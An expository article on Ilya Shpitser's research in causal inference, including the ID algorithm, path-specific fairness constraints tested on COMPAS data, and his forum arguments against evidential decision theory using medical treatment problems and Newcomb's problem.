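# Ilya Shpitser on causal inference, decision theory and AI risk

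## Shpitser's research on calculating causal effects

Ilya Shpitser is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who works on causal inference, the study of how to use observational data to determine what effect an action would have. For years he also commented on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, decision theory and the risks of artificial intelligence. The decision theorists there had adopted the causal diagrams of Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Shpitser had done his doctorate under Pearl and had proved some of the main theorems about those diagrams, so his objections were hard to dismiss, even when he made them in forum comments.

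Pearl chaired the committee for Shpitser's doctoral thesis, *Complete Identification Methods for Causal Inference* (2008). Shpitser then held a postdoctoral post in Eleazar Eskin's bioinformatics group at UCLA, followed by a research fellowship in epidemiology at the Harvard School of Public Health, according to the VideoLectures biography *Ilya Shpitser*. In 2017 Shpitser, by then an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins, won a $5,000 prize for teaching material that brought causal inference to master's students, according to the American Statistical Association's *2017 Causality in Statistics Award Winner Announced* (2017). (Pearl had founded the prize with a donation and co-chaired that year's committee.) ScholarLink's *Dr. Ilya Shpitser* gives the present rank as associate professor. ML Anthology's *Shpitser, Ilya* lists three papers from 2025, and two more followed in 2026. In *A Characterization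 of the Orthocomplement of the Tangent Space*, Phung and Shpitser (2026) worked on getting precise estimates from graphical models. In *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions*, Chen and Shpitser (2026) devised a score for picking an outcome's direct causes from a list of candidates.

### Seeing and doing

One of Chen and Shpitser's examples concerns a community near a coal mine with a high rate of lung cancer. A researcher suspects smoking, living close to the mine, or working in it. Education and genes may affect both these exposures and the disease, but nobody has measured them. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to their direct effects, so education would have one arrow to smoking and another to cancer. Education is therefore a confounder, a common cause of an action and an outcome that makes the two correlate even if the action does nothing.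 Because it is unmeasured, it is also a hidden common cause.

The probability p(y | a) is the chance of outcome y among cases where the variable A happened to have the value a. Pearl's p(y | do(a)) is instead the chance of y if someone set A to a from outside, as an experimenter does when a coin toss decides who gets a drug. On the graph, do(a) deletes every arrow into A, because A's usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves the other arrows unchanged.

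The two can differ a good deal. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, invented a set of job applicants, half of them men, in which 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a criminal conviction. The employer hires at these rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With a conviction | 6% | 1% |
| Without a conviction | 20% | 5% |

Within each sex a conviction cuts the chance of a job to less than a third. Yet 5.95% of all convicted applicants get hired against 5.15% of the rest, so the raw figures suggest that convictions do no harm. The reason is that almost everyone with a conviction is a man, and this employer prefers men. To find the effect of a conviction, one takes the rates within each sex and averages them by the share of each sex in the whole group. The chance of a job is then 3.5% under do(conviction) and 12.5% under do(no conviction). With C standing for the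 confounders and Σ for a sum over values, the calculation is

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_c p(y | a, c) p(c).

On LessWrong, Shpitser used this difference between seeing and doing to argue against evidential decision theory, the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome if performed.

The adjustment above is the simplest case of the g-formula, which James Robins published in 1986 and which also covers several treatments in sequence. Suppose a doctor gives a first treatment a₁, takes a measurement L, and then gives a second treatment a₂. If no other common causes interfere, the effect of the pair is

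p(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_l p(y | l, a₁, a₂) p(l | a₁).

The g-formula uses the measurement's distribution after the first treatment, because that treatment may have changed that distribution. When the data cover every variable in the graph, the formula gives the effect of any action, but calculating effects is harder when some variables are missing from the data.

Suppose two variables, A and Y, are always equal, with both 0 in half the records and both 1 in the other half. At least two models could produce this data. In the first, a fair coin sets A, and A sets Y. In the second, a hidden fair coin sets both, and A has no effect on Y. If we intervene to set A to 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 1 in the first model but 0.5 in the second, where Y still follows the coin. Collecting more records without intervening can't show which model is right, because both models give the same probabilities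 for those records.

Both models also fit the same graph, which has an arrow from A to Y and a hidden common cause of the two, though in each model one of these links has no influence. So the graph and the data together don't determine the effect of A on Y. Identifying an effect means showing that all models fitting the graph and the data give the same answer for it, usually by producing a formula.

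### The ID algorithm

In 1995, Pearl published the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(a) into expressions without it. The rules justified each step of a derivation but did not specify which steps to take or when to give up. Jin Tian, working with Pearl, supplied a general procedure in 2002. Shpitser and Pearl simplified it into what researchers now call the ID algorithm in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (2006). Their *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006) extended the algorithm to effects within a subgroup, such as patients with a given test result.

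The algorithm takes a causal graph and a query, p(y | do(a)). It first drops every variable that has no causal path to the outcome, or whose only paths run through A. It then groups the remaining variables, putting two together if a hidden common cause links them, directly or through a chain of such links. For each group it calculates a factor, the probability of the group's values if someone set the group's outside causes by hand. Finally, it multiplies the factors and sums over everything except the outcome.

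Calculating the factors is the hard part. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) gives the modern method, which removes the variables outside the group one at a time. The algorithm may remove a variable only if nothing downstream of it is also linked to it by hidden common causes. To remove it, the algorithm divides the current distribution by the probability of that variable given everything not downstream of it, and deletes the arrows and hidden links into it. Because removals only delete links, one removal never prevents a later one. A program can therefore remove any eligible variable it finds without backtracking.

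In the graph A → W → Y, A and Y also have a hidden common cause. In the textbook example, A is smoking, W is tar in the lungs, Y is cancer, and the unmeasured common cause is genes or education. Adjustment fails because the confounder is missing from the data. The ID algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. W and Y both stay, since W causes Y. The hidden common cause joins Y to A and does not touch W, so W and Y form separate groups, and p(y | do(a)) = Σ_w p(w | do(a)) p(y | do(w)).
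2. For the factor of W, the algorithm removes Y, which has nothing downstream, and then A. No hidden cause connects A with W, so the factor is simply p(w | a).
3. For the factor of Y, it cannot start with A, because Y is downstream of A and shares a hidden cause with it. It can start with W. Dividing p(a, w, y) by p(w | a) leaves p(a) p(y | a, w). With the arrow from A to W gone, A no longer affects Y, and summing over A gives Σ_a′ p(y | w, a′) p(a′).
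4. Multiplying and summing gives the answer:

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_w p(w | a) Σ_a′ p(y | w, a′) p(a′).

Here a is the value someone sets, and a′ runs over all the values A takes in the population. This is the front-door formula, and every term in it comes from ordinary data on smoking, tar and cancer.

The two coin models show why a third variable can make an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable. Suppose W lies between A and Y and copies A nine times in ten. In the first model, Y copies W. In the second, the hidden coin still sets both A and Y, and W has no effect on Y. The data now differ because, in the tenth of cases where W differs from A, Y matches W in the first model and A in the second. The formula correctly gives the probability that Y = 1 under do(A = 1) as 0.9 from the first model's data and 0.5 from the second's.

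The formula depends on two assumptions built into the graph, that smoking affects cancer only through tar and that tar shares no hidden cause with smoking or with cancer. If smoking also damages the lungs by some other route, the formula will still return a number, but it will usually be wrong. The algorithm works out what follows from a graph, but someone has to supply the graph and defend it.

### What completeness means

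An algorithm of this kind is sound if its formulas are correct. It is complete if, whenever it reports failure, no other method could have succeeded with the same graph and the same kind of data. Completeness is the stronger and more surprising property. Proving it takes something like a general version of the coin example, which shows that for each failure there are two models with the same graph and observed distribution but different values for the effect.

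Shpitser and Pearl found that every failure comes with a structure in the graph that they named a hedge. It consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other. Hidden common causes connect the variables within each group, and arrows within each group lead down to the same final variables. These final variables either are the outcome or affect it by paths that avoid the action. The larger group includes a variable that the action sets, and the smaller group includes none. The smallest hedge is the graph of the coin example, with {Y} inside {A, Y}. A researcher who finds a hedge can stop looking for another formula and either measure or assume something more.

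Several people share the credit for this. Tian and Pearl had the procedure but did not know whether the effects it failed on could be calculated some other way. Huang and Valtorta proved that they could not in *Identifiability in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2006), independently of Shpitser and Pearl and in the same year. Their *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006) also showed that the do-calculus can derive a formula for every effect that has one, which Shpitser and Pearl proved as well.

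Shpitser's 2023 note corrects an error in the 2006 work. A corollary had stated that an effect is identifiable exactly when no hedge exists for it or for any smaller query made from some of its actions and outcomes. Ema Perkovic brought Shpitser a counterexample, a graph in which one can calculate the effect of setting A₁ and A₂ together but not the effect of setting A₂ alone. Setting another variable deletes more arrows, and the effect may be identifiable in the simpler graph that remains even if it wasn't in the original. The error affected only this shortcut for spotting failures, so the algorithm is still valid and complete. Researchers still study the algorithm itself, as in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (2026).

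Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, extended this research to counterfactuals, which combine what happened with what would have happened under a different action. They rank causal questions by the information needed to answer them, from associations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals. The work on fairness depends on counterfactuals of this kind.

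### Discrimination as an effect along forbidden paths

Nabi and Shpitser base their definition of discrimination on a 1996 ruling by a United States appeals court. The court described the central question in an employment-discrimination case as a counterfactual one, namely whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of another race, sex or age and everything else had been equal. Gender may influence a hiring decision directly or through qualifications, which an employer may legitimately consider. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as the part of the effect that operates through impermissible causal paths.

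Nabi and Shpitser use path-specific effects to measure that part. Let M be the applicant's qualifications, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the decision if gender were a but the qualifications were what they would have been under gender a′. Comparing this with the decision if gender were a′ throughout isolates the direct path from gender to the decision. Nabi and Shpitser give a real example of such a mixture. A nicotine patch gives the body a smoker's nicotine without the smoke, so it activates some of the paths from smoking to ill health but not others.

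The graph does not show which paths should be closed. They suggest that gender may properly affect hiring at a construction firm through a test of physical strength, but not through the number of children an applicant has. For an accounting job, an effect through the strength test would also be improper.

Once someone has chosen the forbidden paths, the remaining work is statistical. Nabi and Shpitser fit a predictive model by maximum likelihood, the usual method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, while keeping the effect along those paths within fixed bounds. The result approximates a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real one among those that satisfy the bounds. New applicants still come from the real world, and some of their recorded features reflect its unfairness. The method therefore deliberately discards information by averaging over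 those features instead of using them.

Nabi and Shpitser tried this on COMPAS, a risk score that United States courts have used in deciding whether to hold defendants before trial. ProPublica had obtained records from Broward County, Florida, covering more than 11,000 people. Nabi and Shpitser predicted whether Black and white defendants would reoffend, treating the path from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct path from race as forbidden. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. When they held that ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model lowered accuracy further, to 64.0%.

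An accuracy gap of about two points, reported without margins of error, is weak support for preferring the constraint to the cruder remedy of dropping race. Nabi and Shpitser have a better argument, which is that dropping race need not remove discrimination as they define it. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, did not use race as an input, yet Nabi and Shpitser estimated a ratio of 2.1 for its score. That figure also calls for caution, because Northpointe's model was secret and they had to approximate it from a handful of variables.

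In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser moved from predictions to decisions. Their motivating example is a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which calls merit a visit. Unfair past decisions may have tainted the data, and a new decision rule may add unfairness of its own. They show that constraining the models of race and of the permitted intermediate variables keeps the forbidden effects at zero, whichever rule the agency adopts and however outcomes respond to it. This guarantee applies to the population as a whole and requires the causal graph to be correct.

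They returned to the COMPAS data, this time with 5,278 defendants, and treated a score of 7 or more as a decision to detain. The data contain no measure of how good a decision was, so they defined their own: plus 1 for releasing someone who does not reoffend, minus 1 for detaining anyone, and minus θ for releasing someone who does reoffend. For most values of θ, the fair rule narrowed the racial gap in detention compared with the unconstrained rule but did not close it. With θ above 3, both rules detained more people than the existing scores would have. The penalty chosen for a mistaken release therefore matters at least as much as the fairness constraint.

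Part of the gap remained because prior convictions still counted as a fair path. Somebody must decide which paths are unfair, and reasonable people will disagree. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a conviction record already contains discrimination, and a model that closes only the direct path lets it through. Nabi and colleagues concede that constraining the path through convictions would shrink the gap further, but they leave the choice of paths to policymakers, lawyers, ethicists or the public and do not defend any particular one. This is a real limitation, though rival measures share it. A test that compares hiring rates between groups would have passed the employer in the invented example above, who treats convicted applicants far worse than others of the same sex. Such a test also depends on a judgment about which differences matter, but makes that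 judgment less explicit.

The original method requires a difficult constrained search. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, later made the computation easier by deriving explicit solutions for two common measures of prediction error. Shpitser has held that research on fairness and robustness is more relevant to AI safety than puzzles about idealised agents are.

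Hidden common causes can make this method fail, as they can ordinary effect calculations, because the data may not determine the effect along a forbidden path. For such cases, Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu proposed in 2017 to cut paths out of the graph until the effect could be calculated. Nabi and Shpitser called this "redefining success", because if the original graph was correct, a correction worked out in a different graph is not guaranteed to hold for real defendants. They preferred to measure the hidden cause or find limits on the size of the effect. A third option is to constrain a larger set of paths whose joint effect can be calculated, but this works only if the effects along those paths are all in the same direction. Where none of this is possible, they thought it better to have no method yet than a correction that leaves the discrimination in place.

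## The medical problems posed to evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), both rank acts by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. They differ over which probability to use. If u(y) is the value of outcome y, a follower of either theory picks the act a with the highest score:

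EDT: Σ_y u(y) p(y | a)

CDT: Σ_y u(y) p(y | do(a))

CDT comes in several versions. This one uses Pearl's notation, and it is the one Shpitser had in mind.

Philosophers often illustrate the difference with the smoking lesion. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a lesion tends to cause both. A naive follower of EDT would abstain, because p(cancer | smoking) is higher than p(cancer | not smoking) and avoiding cancer matters more than the pleasure of smoking. But abstaining won't change whether Susan has the lesion. In the causal graph, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, but there is no arrow between smoking and cancer. Intervening to set whether she smokes deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking, and her chance of cancer is then the same either way. Under CDT she should smoke, and most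 people who discuss the case agree.

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe the intuition in favor of EDT. Someone who wants to know how well an act would turn out should consider only the worlds in which they perform it, and the ordinary conditional probability describes those worlds. The LessWrong post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* defends even the naive rule. Its author considers it significant that smoking does cause cancer, so the correlation was a good guide outside the thought experiment.

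Shpitser preferred an example in which the correlation is misleading. HIV patients who receive HAART, a combination of antiretroviral drugs, die more often than those who don't, because doctors give it to people who are already very sick. Nobody has recorded how sick each patient was. The death rate among treated patients, E[death | HAART], makes HAART look deadly. A doctor who trusted that figure would withhold a drug that saves lives, and Shpitser wrote that a doctor who decided by such figures should go to jail.

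### Four treatment decisions

Shpitser gave the fullest version of this challenge in the comments under *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a LessWrong post in which the user Pallas defended evidential reasoning. He posed four problems and gave their solutions. In each, a new patient arrives from the same population as the patients in the data, the doctor learns nothing else about them, and the aim is to prevent death or disease. Shpitser assumed large samples and a known causal graph, so sampling error and doubts about the graph do not affect the answers. Defenders of EDT had to supply a procedure that solved all four problems without causal vocabulary.

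The easiest problem involves a randomised trial. Chance alone decided who got the drug, so the drug and survival have no common cause and the graph is A → Y. The doctor should give the drug if p(death | drug) is lower than p(death | no drug). The probability of death is the same whether we observe that a patient got the drug or intervene to give it, so EDT and CDT make the same recommendation.

In the next problem, doctors chose whom to treat by looking at each patient's vital signs, C, which they recorded. The graph has arrows from C to the drug and to death, and from the drug to death. Suppose the vitals simply show whether a patient is sick or healthy, with these invented numbers:

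| | Share of patients | Share given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Healthy | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

Four in five of the treated patients were sick, so their death rate was 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%, or 33%. Only one in five of the untreated patients was sick, and 20% of them died. The drug therefore appears to raise the death rate, although it lowers it among both the sick and the healthy. Because the vitals account for all the confounding, the doctor can adjust for them as in the hiring example, weighting each group's death rate by p(c), the group's share of all patients. The adjusted death rate is 22.5% with the drug and 35% without it, so the doctor should give the drug to the new patient. Shpitser pointed out that this problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with the patient's condition corresponding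 to the lesion.

The third problem has two stages. Patients are randomly assigned to get a first dose, A₀, or not. Doctors then record the patients' vitals, C, and decide who gets a second dose, A₁, based on the vitals and whether the patient got the first dose. In the graph, the first dose affects the vitals, the second dose and survival. The vitals affect the second dose, which affects survival, and a hidden state of health may influence both the vitals and survival. The vitals therefore confound the effect of the second dose on survival, but they are also an effect of the first dose. The doctor should choose the values of A₀ and A₁ with the lowest death rate by the g-formula, which here weights p(death | a₀, c, a₁) by p(c | a₀) and sums over c. This solution also holds if the vitals affect survival directly.

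Weighting by p(c), as in the previous problem, would give the wrong answer here. Suppose that the first dose works only by improving the vitals, which are good in 80% of those who get it and 40% of those who don't. The death rate is 10% with good vitals and 50% with bad ones, and the second dose does nothing. With the correct weights, the death rate is 18% with the first dose and 34% without it. But if half the patients got the first dose, 60% of all patients have good vitals, and weighting by p(c) gives 26% either way. The dose wrongly appears useless because this calculation assumes that good vitals are equally common with and without it.

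The hidden state of health also distorts the comparison. A patient whose vitals are bad despite the first dose is probably in worse underlying health than one whose vitals are bad without it, so comparing the two makes the dose look worse than it is. Weighting by p(c | a₀) avoids this too, because the average then covers everyone who got a given first dose, and randomisation made those groups alike at the start.

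Shpitser's last problem is a hypothetical study of whether eating faeces prevents stomach cancer. Any protection comes entirely from gut bacteria, W, which the researchers measured. People who choose to do this probably differ from others in unrecorded ways, U, that may also affect their risk of cancer. The graph is the same as in the smoking and tar example, with W in place of tar and U as the hidden common cause, so the front-door formula applies. The doctor should recommend the treatment if the formula gives a lower risk of cancer with it than without.

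### Shpitser's dilemma

The formula changes from problem to problem because the graph does. The records in the table above, for example, would be identical if chance had decided who got the drug and the sickness were a side effect that developed later in 80% of treated patients and 20% of the others. In that case, the raw comparison would be the right one, and the drug would raise the death rate from 20% to 33%. A doctor who has only the records can't tell whether the drug saves about one patient in eight or kills about one in eight.

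Shpitser explained the general point with a metaphor of Pearl's. A complete description of how light reflects off a cup lets someone draw the cup from any angle, but does not determine what the cup will look like after it is smashed on a table. Observed probabilities are like the description, and probabilities under interventions are like the shapes of the broken cup.

Shpitser argued that these problems pose a dilemma for EDT. If its followers may use only probabilities of observed variables, they lack the information to solve the problems. If they may also use causal graphs, confounders and the g-formula, they have reinvented CDT under different terminology. Shpitser challenged them to find a textbook definition of EDT that mentions do(a), and complained that it was too easy to say "that is what we meant all along" after others had done the hard work. By Shpitser's account, few people engaged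 with the problems themselves, though Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried at a workshop to solve the two-stage problem by non-causal means and ran out of time.

### The doctor's own act

Defenders of EDT replied that Shpitser had picked the wrong conditional probability. The death rate among treated patients in the records is p(death | some doctor gave the drug). The deciding doctor needs p(death | I give this patient the drug), and the doctor's own act is not a random draw from the records. People who throw away expensive things are richer than average, but nobody should expect to get rich by throwing things away. Pallas gave a similar example, in which a patient awaiting a biopsy result gives a false address so that no bad news can arrive. Patients who get no letter may usually be healthy, but this patient knows why no letter came and learns nothing from its absence.

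In the observational study this reply leads to the right number. The new doctor has not seen the patient's vitals, so the decision can't depend on them and provides no evidence about them. The patient is as likely to be sick as anyone in the population, and

p(death | I give the drug) = Σ_c p(death | drug, c) p(c) = 22.5%.

This calculation doesn't use do(a), but the doctor has kept the death rates within each group and discarded the link between sickness and treatment. If the sickness were a side effect of the drug, the doctor would have to keep that link, because the drug would make people sick whoever prescribed it. To know which parts of the records will still hold, the doctor must know which way the causal arrows point. An evidentialist can therefore reach the correct answer with this reply, but Shpitser is still right that doing so takes causal knowledge.

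Some defenders accepted this and saw no problem in it. A Bayesian can have beliefs about anything, they argued, including about which causal graph is correct. Such an agent assigns each graph G a probability in the light of the data, works out what each implies for the agent's own situation, and averages:

p(y | I do x, data) = Σ_G p(G | data) p(y | I do x, G, data).

The agent then maximises expected utility as EDT requires. Shpitser called this an ontological error, arguing that probability distributions describe uncertainty, not causation. That objection seems too strong, since people can be uncertain about what causes what. Shpitser also acknowledged that the four problems could include a prior over causal graphs, which he had left out only to keep them simple.

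The two accounts of the drug fit the records equally well, so according to the formula, the records don't change the doctor's relative confidence in them. If the doctor favours one, the causal information must come from the prior or from some further fact, such as whether the patients fell ill before they took the drug.

In another reply, about the two-stage problem, a critic imagined a doctor who has given the first dose and now has the patient's vitals. Shpitser's formula averages over the vitals, and the critic said it would be absurd to ignore them when choosing the second dose. Shpitser insisted that p(death | a₀, c, a₁) was the wrong quantity and would give biased results. The two were answering different questions. Shpitser's formula compares fixed pairs of doses for a patient whose vitals nobody will see. The critic's doctor has seen the vitals and has only the second dose left to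 choose, and the critic was right about that case. In the data, the second dose depended only on the first dose and the vitals, so among patients alike in both, p(death | a₀, c, a₁) does give the effect of the second dose.

The same reasoning yields a better plan than any fixed pair of doses. For each first dose and each possible set of vitals, the planner finds the second dose with the lowest death rate. The planner then averages those lowest rates for each first dose, using the weights p(c | a₀), and picks the first dose with the lowest average. A defender of EDT in the discussion proposed that an evidential agent could decide this way, one stage at a time, and would always agree with CDT. The proposal is sound, but it relies on the graph to establish that no hidden cause links either choice to survival. The agent also can't choose the first dose just by looking up how patients fared after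 each one, because the doctors who gave those patients their second dose may have followed a worse rule.

### The tickle defence

The best-known defence of EDT in philosophy concerns the smoking lesion. Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that a lesion would presumably make people smoke by making them want to. Susan can notice this craving, or "tickle", before she decides. The craving is bad news, since it suggests that she has the lesion, but once she knows about it her choice tells her nothing further:

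p(cancer | smoking, craving) = p(cancer | not smoking, craving).

EDT and CDT agree that she may as well smoke. Vassend (2022) explains why in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*. In the graph, the craving lies on the path from the hidden cause to smoking, so holding the craving fixed removes the misleading correlation, just as holding the hidden cause fixed would.

The defence assumes that the lesion acts only through Susan's desires and beliefs, and that she knows these well enough. Pallas, though a supporter of evidential reasoning, denied that the defence fits the standard medical version of the problem and thought it trivial where it does fit. A commenter on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* was more sympathetic, arguing that if Susan really follows EDT, the lesion can influence her decision only through her preferences, which she can observe. If the lesion instead corrupts her reasoning,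 she may no longer be following EDT, and it is then unclear what it means to ask what EDT recommends to her.

Whether or not the tickle defence works for Susan, it does little to help with Shpitser's doctor. The confounder in the observational study is the patient's condition, which influenced other doctors' earlier choices, so the new doctor has no craving to notice. The correlation doesn't hold for the new doctor because this doctor decides without having seen the vitals. The relevant reply is therefore the one about the doctor's own act.

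The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses the tickle defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length argument for EDT. Ahmed regards EDT as the simpler theory, because it needs no notion of causation, and asks whether CDT ever gives better advice in return. In cases like the smoking lesion it does not, since both theories recommend smoking. Ahmed then looks for cases where CDT does worse. In one, Bob has written down a proposition P, that the past state of the world was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2. She can choose between two bets:

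| | If P is true | If P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Alice can't affect the past, and Bet 1 pays more whatever the past was like, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if her choices have past causes, as the example assumes, taking Bet 1 makes it certain that P is false, and she loses a dollar. Taking Bet 2 makes it certain that P is true, and she wins a dollar, so EDT favours Bet 2.

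This is a strong case against CDT for anyone who accepts the set-up. It doesn't meet Shpitser's challenge, though, because Alice knows from the description of the bets what each choice would be evidence of, whereas the doctor in Shpitser's problems must work that out from a file of records. Ahmed's argument is about how to use conditional probabilities once one has them, so it doesn't help the doctor get them.

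### When it is best to do nothing

Vassend attacks EDT with examples that involve no misleading correlation. In one, your computer works well but sometimes freezes, you know nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone, because doing so won't change how likely it is to work, and any attempt to fix it will make it less likely to work.

The two reasons can't both be true if one expresses them in EDT's conditional probabilities. Suppose the computer will work with probability 90% if you leave it alone and 50% if you meddle, and there is a 10% chance that you will meddle. Your overall probability that it will work is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86%. Learning that you will leave it alone raises this to 90%, so leaving it alone does make a difference. The overall probability is an average over everything you might do, so it is always lower than the probability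 given the best act if you might do something worse. CDT instead compares each act with how the computer behaves if nobody intervenes. Leaving it alone changes nothing and meddling makes it less likely to work, so both reasons hold.

An evidentialist can answer that EDT still ranks leaving the computer alone first. Vassend thinks this answer has real drawbacks, because a theory of rational choice should also explain why an act is best. That demand is fair, but the resulting objection is milder than Shpitser's, because a naive evidentialist will make the right decision about the computer, though for a slightly odd reason, but will withhold a drug that saves lives.

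### How much of the dispute is about a name

Vassend also raises a version of Shpitser's dilemma. If evidentialists may adopt any conditional probabilities they like, they can set p(cancer | smoking) equal to p(cancer | do(smoking)) and always agree with CDT. The debate becomes empty unless there are limits on how they justify their probabilities.

Shpitser held that anyone who uses the causal calculus to decide is using CDT or an extension of it. One opponent answered that this was like banning the Pythagorean theorem from EDT because it belongs to "Pythagorean Decision Theory". The opponent added that a researcher can use causal analysis to find out whether a drug affects cancer without choosing any act, and so without adopting any decision theory. Another participant suggested that people were using two ideas of a decision theory, one that takes a description of the problem, including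 data, and returns an act, and one that starts from a finished model. Shpitser held the first view. On the second, the probabilities are part of EDT's input, just as the graph is part of CDT's.

Shpitser's test does favour CDT in this respect. In the HAART problem, Shpitser gave CDT the causal graph as well as the data, but gave EDT only the data, because EDT's definition has no place for a graph. An evidentialist who knows the graph but may not use it will fail, but this follows from a rule about what counts as EDT. However, it is a mathematical fact that the data alone don't determine the treatment's effect, whichever decision theory a doctor uses. This also means that evidentialists can't do without causal assumptions altogether, as many of them have hoped to.

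The second half of the dilemma, that EDT with causal knowledge has become CDT, is true only where the two always recommend the same act. They do in all four problems, because the doctor's choice has no link to the patient's health beyond what the doctor already knows. Pallas described a case where such a link remains, so that EDT and CDT can recommend different acts even with the same causal graph. Suppose a drug helps the sick and harms the healthy, and a reliable predictor reveals that the patients of doctors who withhold it on evidential grounds nearly always turn out to be healthy people with false test results. Pallas would then withhold the drug, since doing so is evidence that the patient was already healthy. A follower of CDT would decide by how likely the patient was to be sick before the choice, since withholding the drug can't change whether the patient was already healthy.

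## Newcomb's problem and the timeless and updateless theories

In Shpitser's medical problems, the doctor's choice affects the patient only through the treatment. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, adds a second connection between choice and outcome, through a prediction of the choice. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

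| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT treats each choice as evidence about the prediction. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

CDT in its usual form intervenes on the act, so the probability q that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, adds a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whatever the friend sees, you would gain $1,000 by taking both. But people who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while those who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor has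 chosen to reward irrationality.

### Intervening on the procedure

Shpitser thought that both calculations misrepresent the problem. In a talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and in comments about it, Shpitser argued that CDT takes one box when the causal graph is correct. EDT takes one box too, but Shpitser said it lacks a proper representation of the problem and will therefore fail on similar ones.

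In the graph Shpitser describes in his comments, the agent's decision procedure causes the act and also, through the predictor, the contents of the opaque box. If the agent intervenes on the procedure and sets it to take one box, the opaque box is full with probability 99% and the expected payoff is $990,000. If the agent sets it to take both, the expected payoff is $11,000. These figures are the same as EDT's, but here they are the effects of an intervention.

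Adding the procedure to the graph is not enough to produce this result. If the agent still intervenes on the act, the intervention removes the arrow from the procedure to the act, and taking both boxes again wins by $1,000. A commenter asked Shpitser whether a causal graph could include a two-way edge for correlations like the one between act and prediction. Shpitser replied that a graph can have any kind of edge, provided one defines what the edge's absence means. In Pearl's graphs a two-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause, and in another family of graphs an undirected edge stands for feedback that has settled into equilibrium. Intervening on the act would also delete a two-headed arrow between act and prediction, so the agent has to intervene on the common cause instead.

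### Spohn's early decision

Shpitser did not claim the idea was original and pointed to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn gave up his defence of taking both boxes, which dated from 1976. He had come to find the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality "self-pitying".

Spohn's argument is easiest to follow in the toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan checks the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you actually drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, and because you know this now, it seems impossible to form the intention.

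Spohn separates the decision from the act. If you put off deciding until noon, you won't drink and won't get the money. If you decide before midnight, and deciding includes refusing to reconsider, your decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness, Spohn concludes that you should decide to drink, and then do it.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the decision comes early enough to influence the predictor. Ellery Eells, who devised the tickle defence, had drawn a graph in which an unknown factor caused both the prediction and the decision. He concluded that an agent aware of their own decision situation should take both boxes, because the act then gives no further evidence about the unknown factor. Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause of the prediction and the act. Awareness can't break the link between them in the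 same way, since the decision is what the agent is evaluating.

When Spohn removes the decision from this graph and keeps only acts and events, he draws an arrow from the act back to the earlier prediction. This "shadow arrow" represents the common cause of the act and the prediction, and does not mean that the act changes the past. It must start at the act because evaluating an act deletes the arrows that point into it, which would remove an arrow from the prediction to the act and the information it carried.

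Spohn still counts this as CDT, because every arrow in the full graph is an ordinary causal one and mere correlations don't affect the choice. He therefore agrees with ordinary CDT about the smoking lesion. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and would not smoke.

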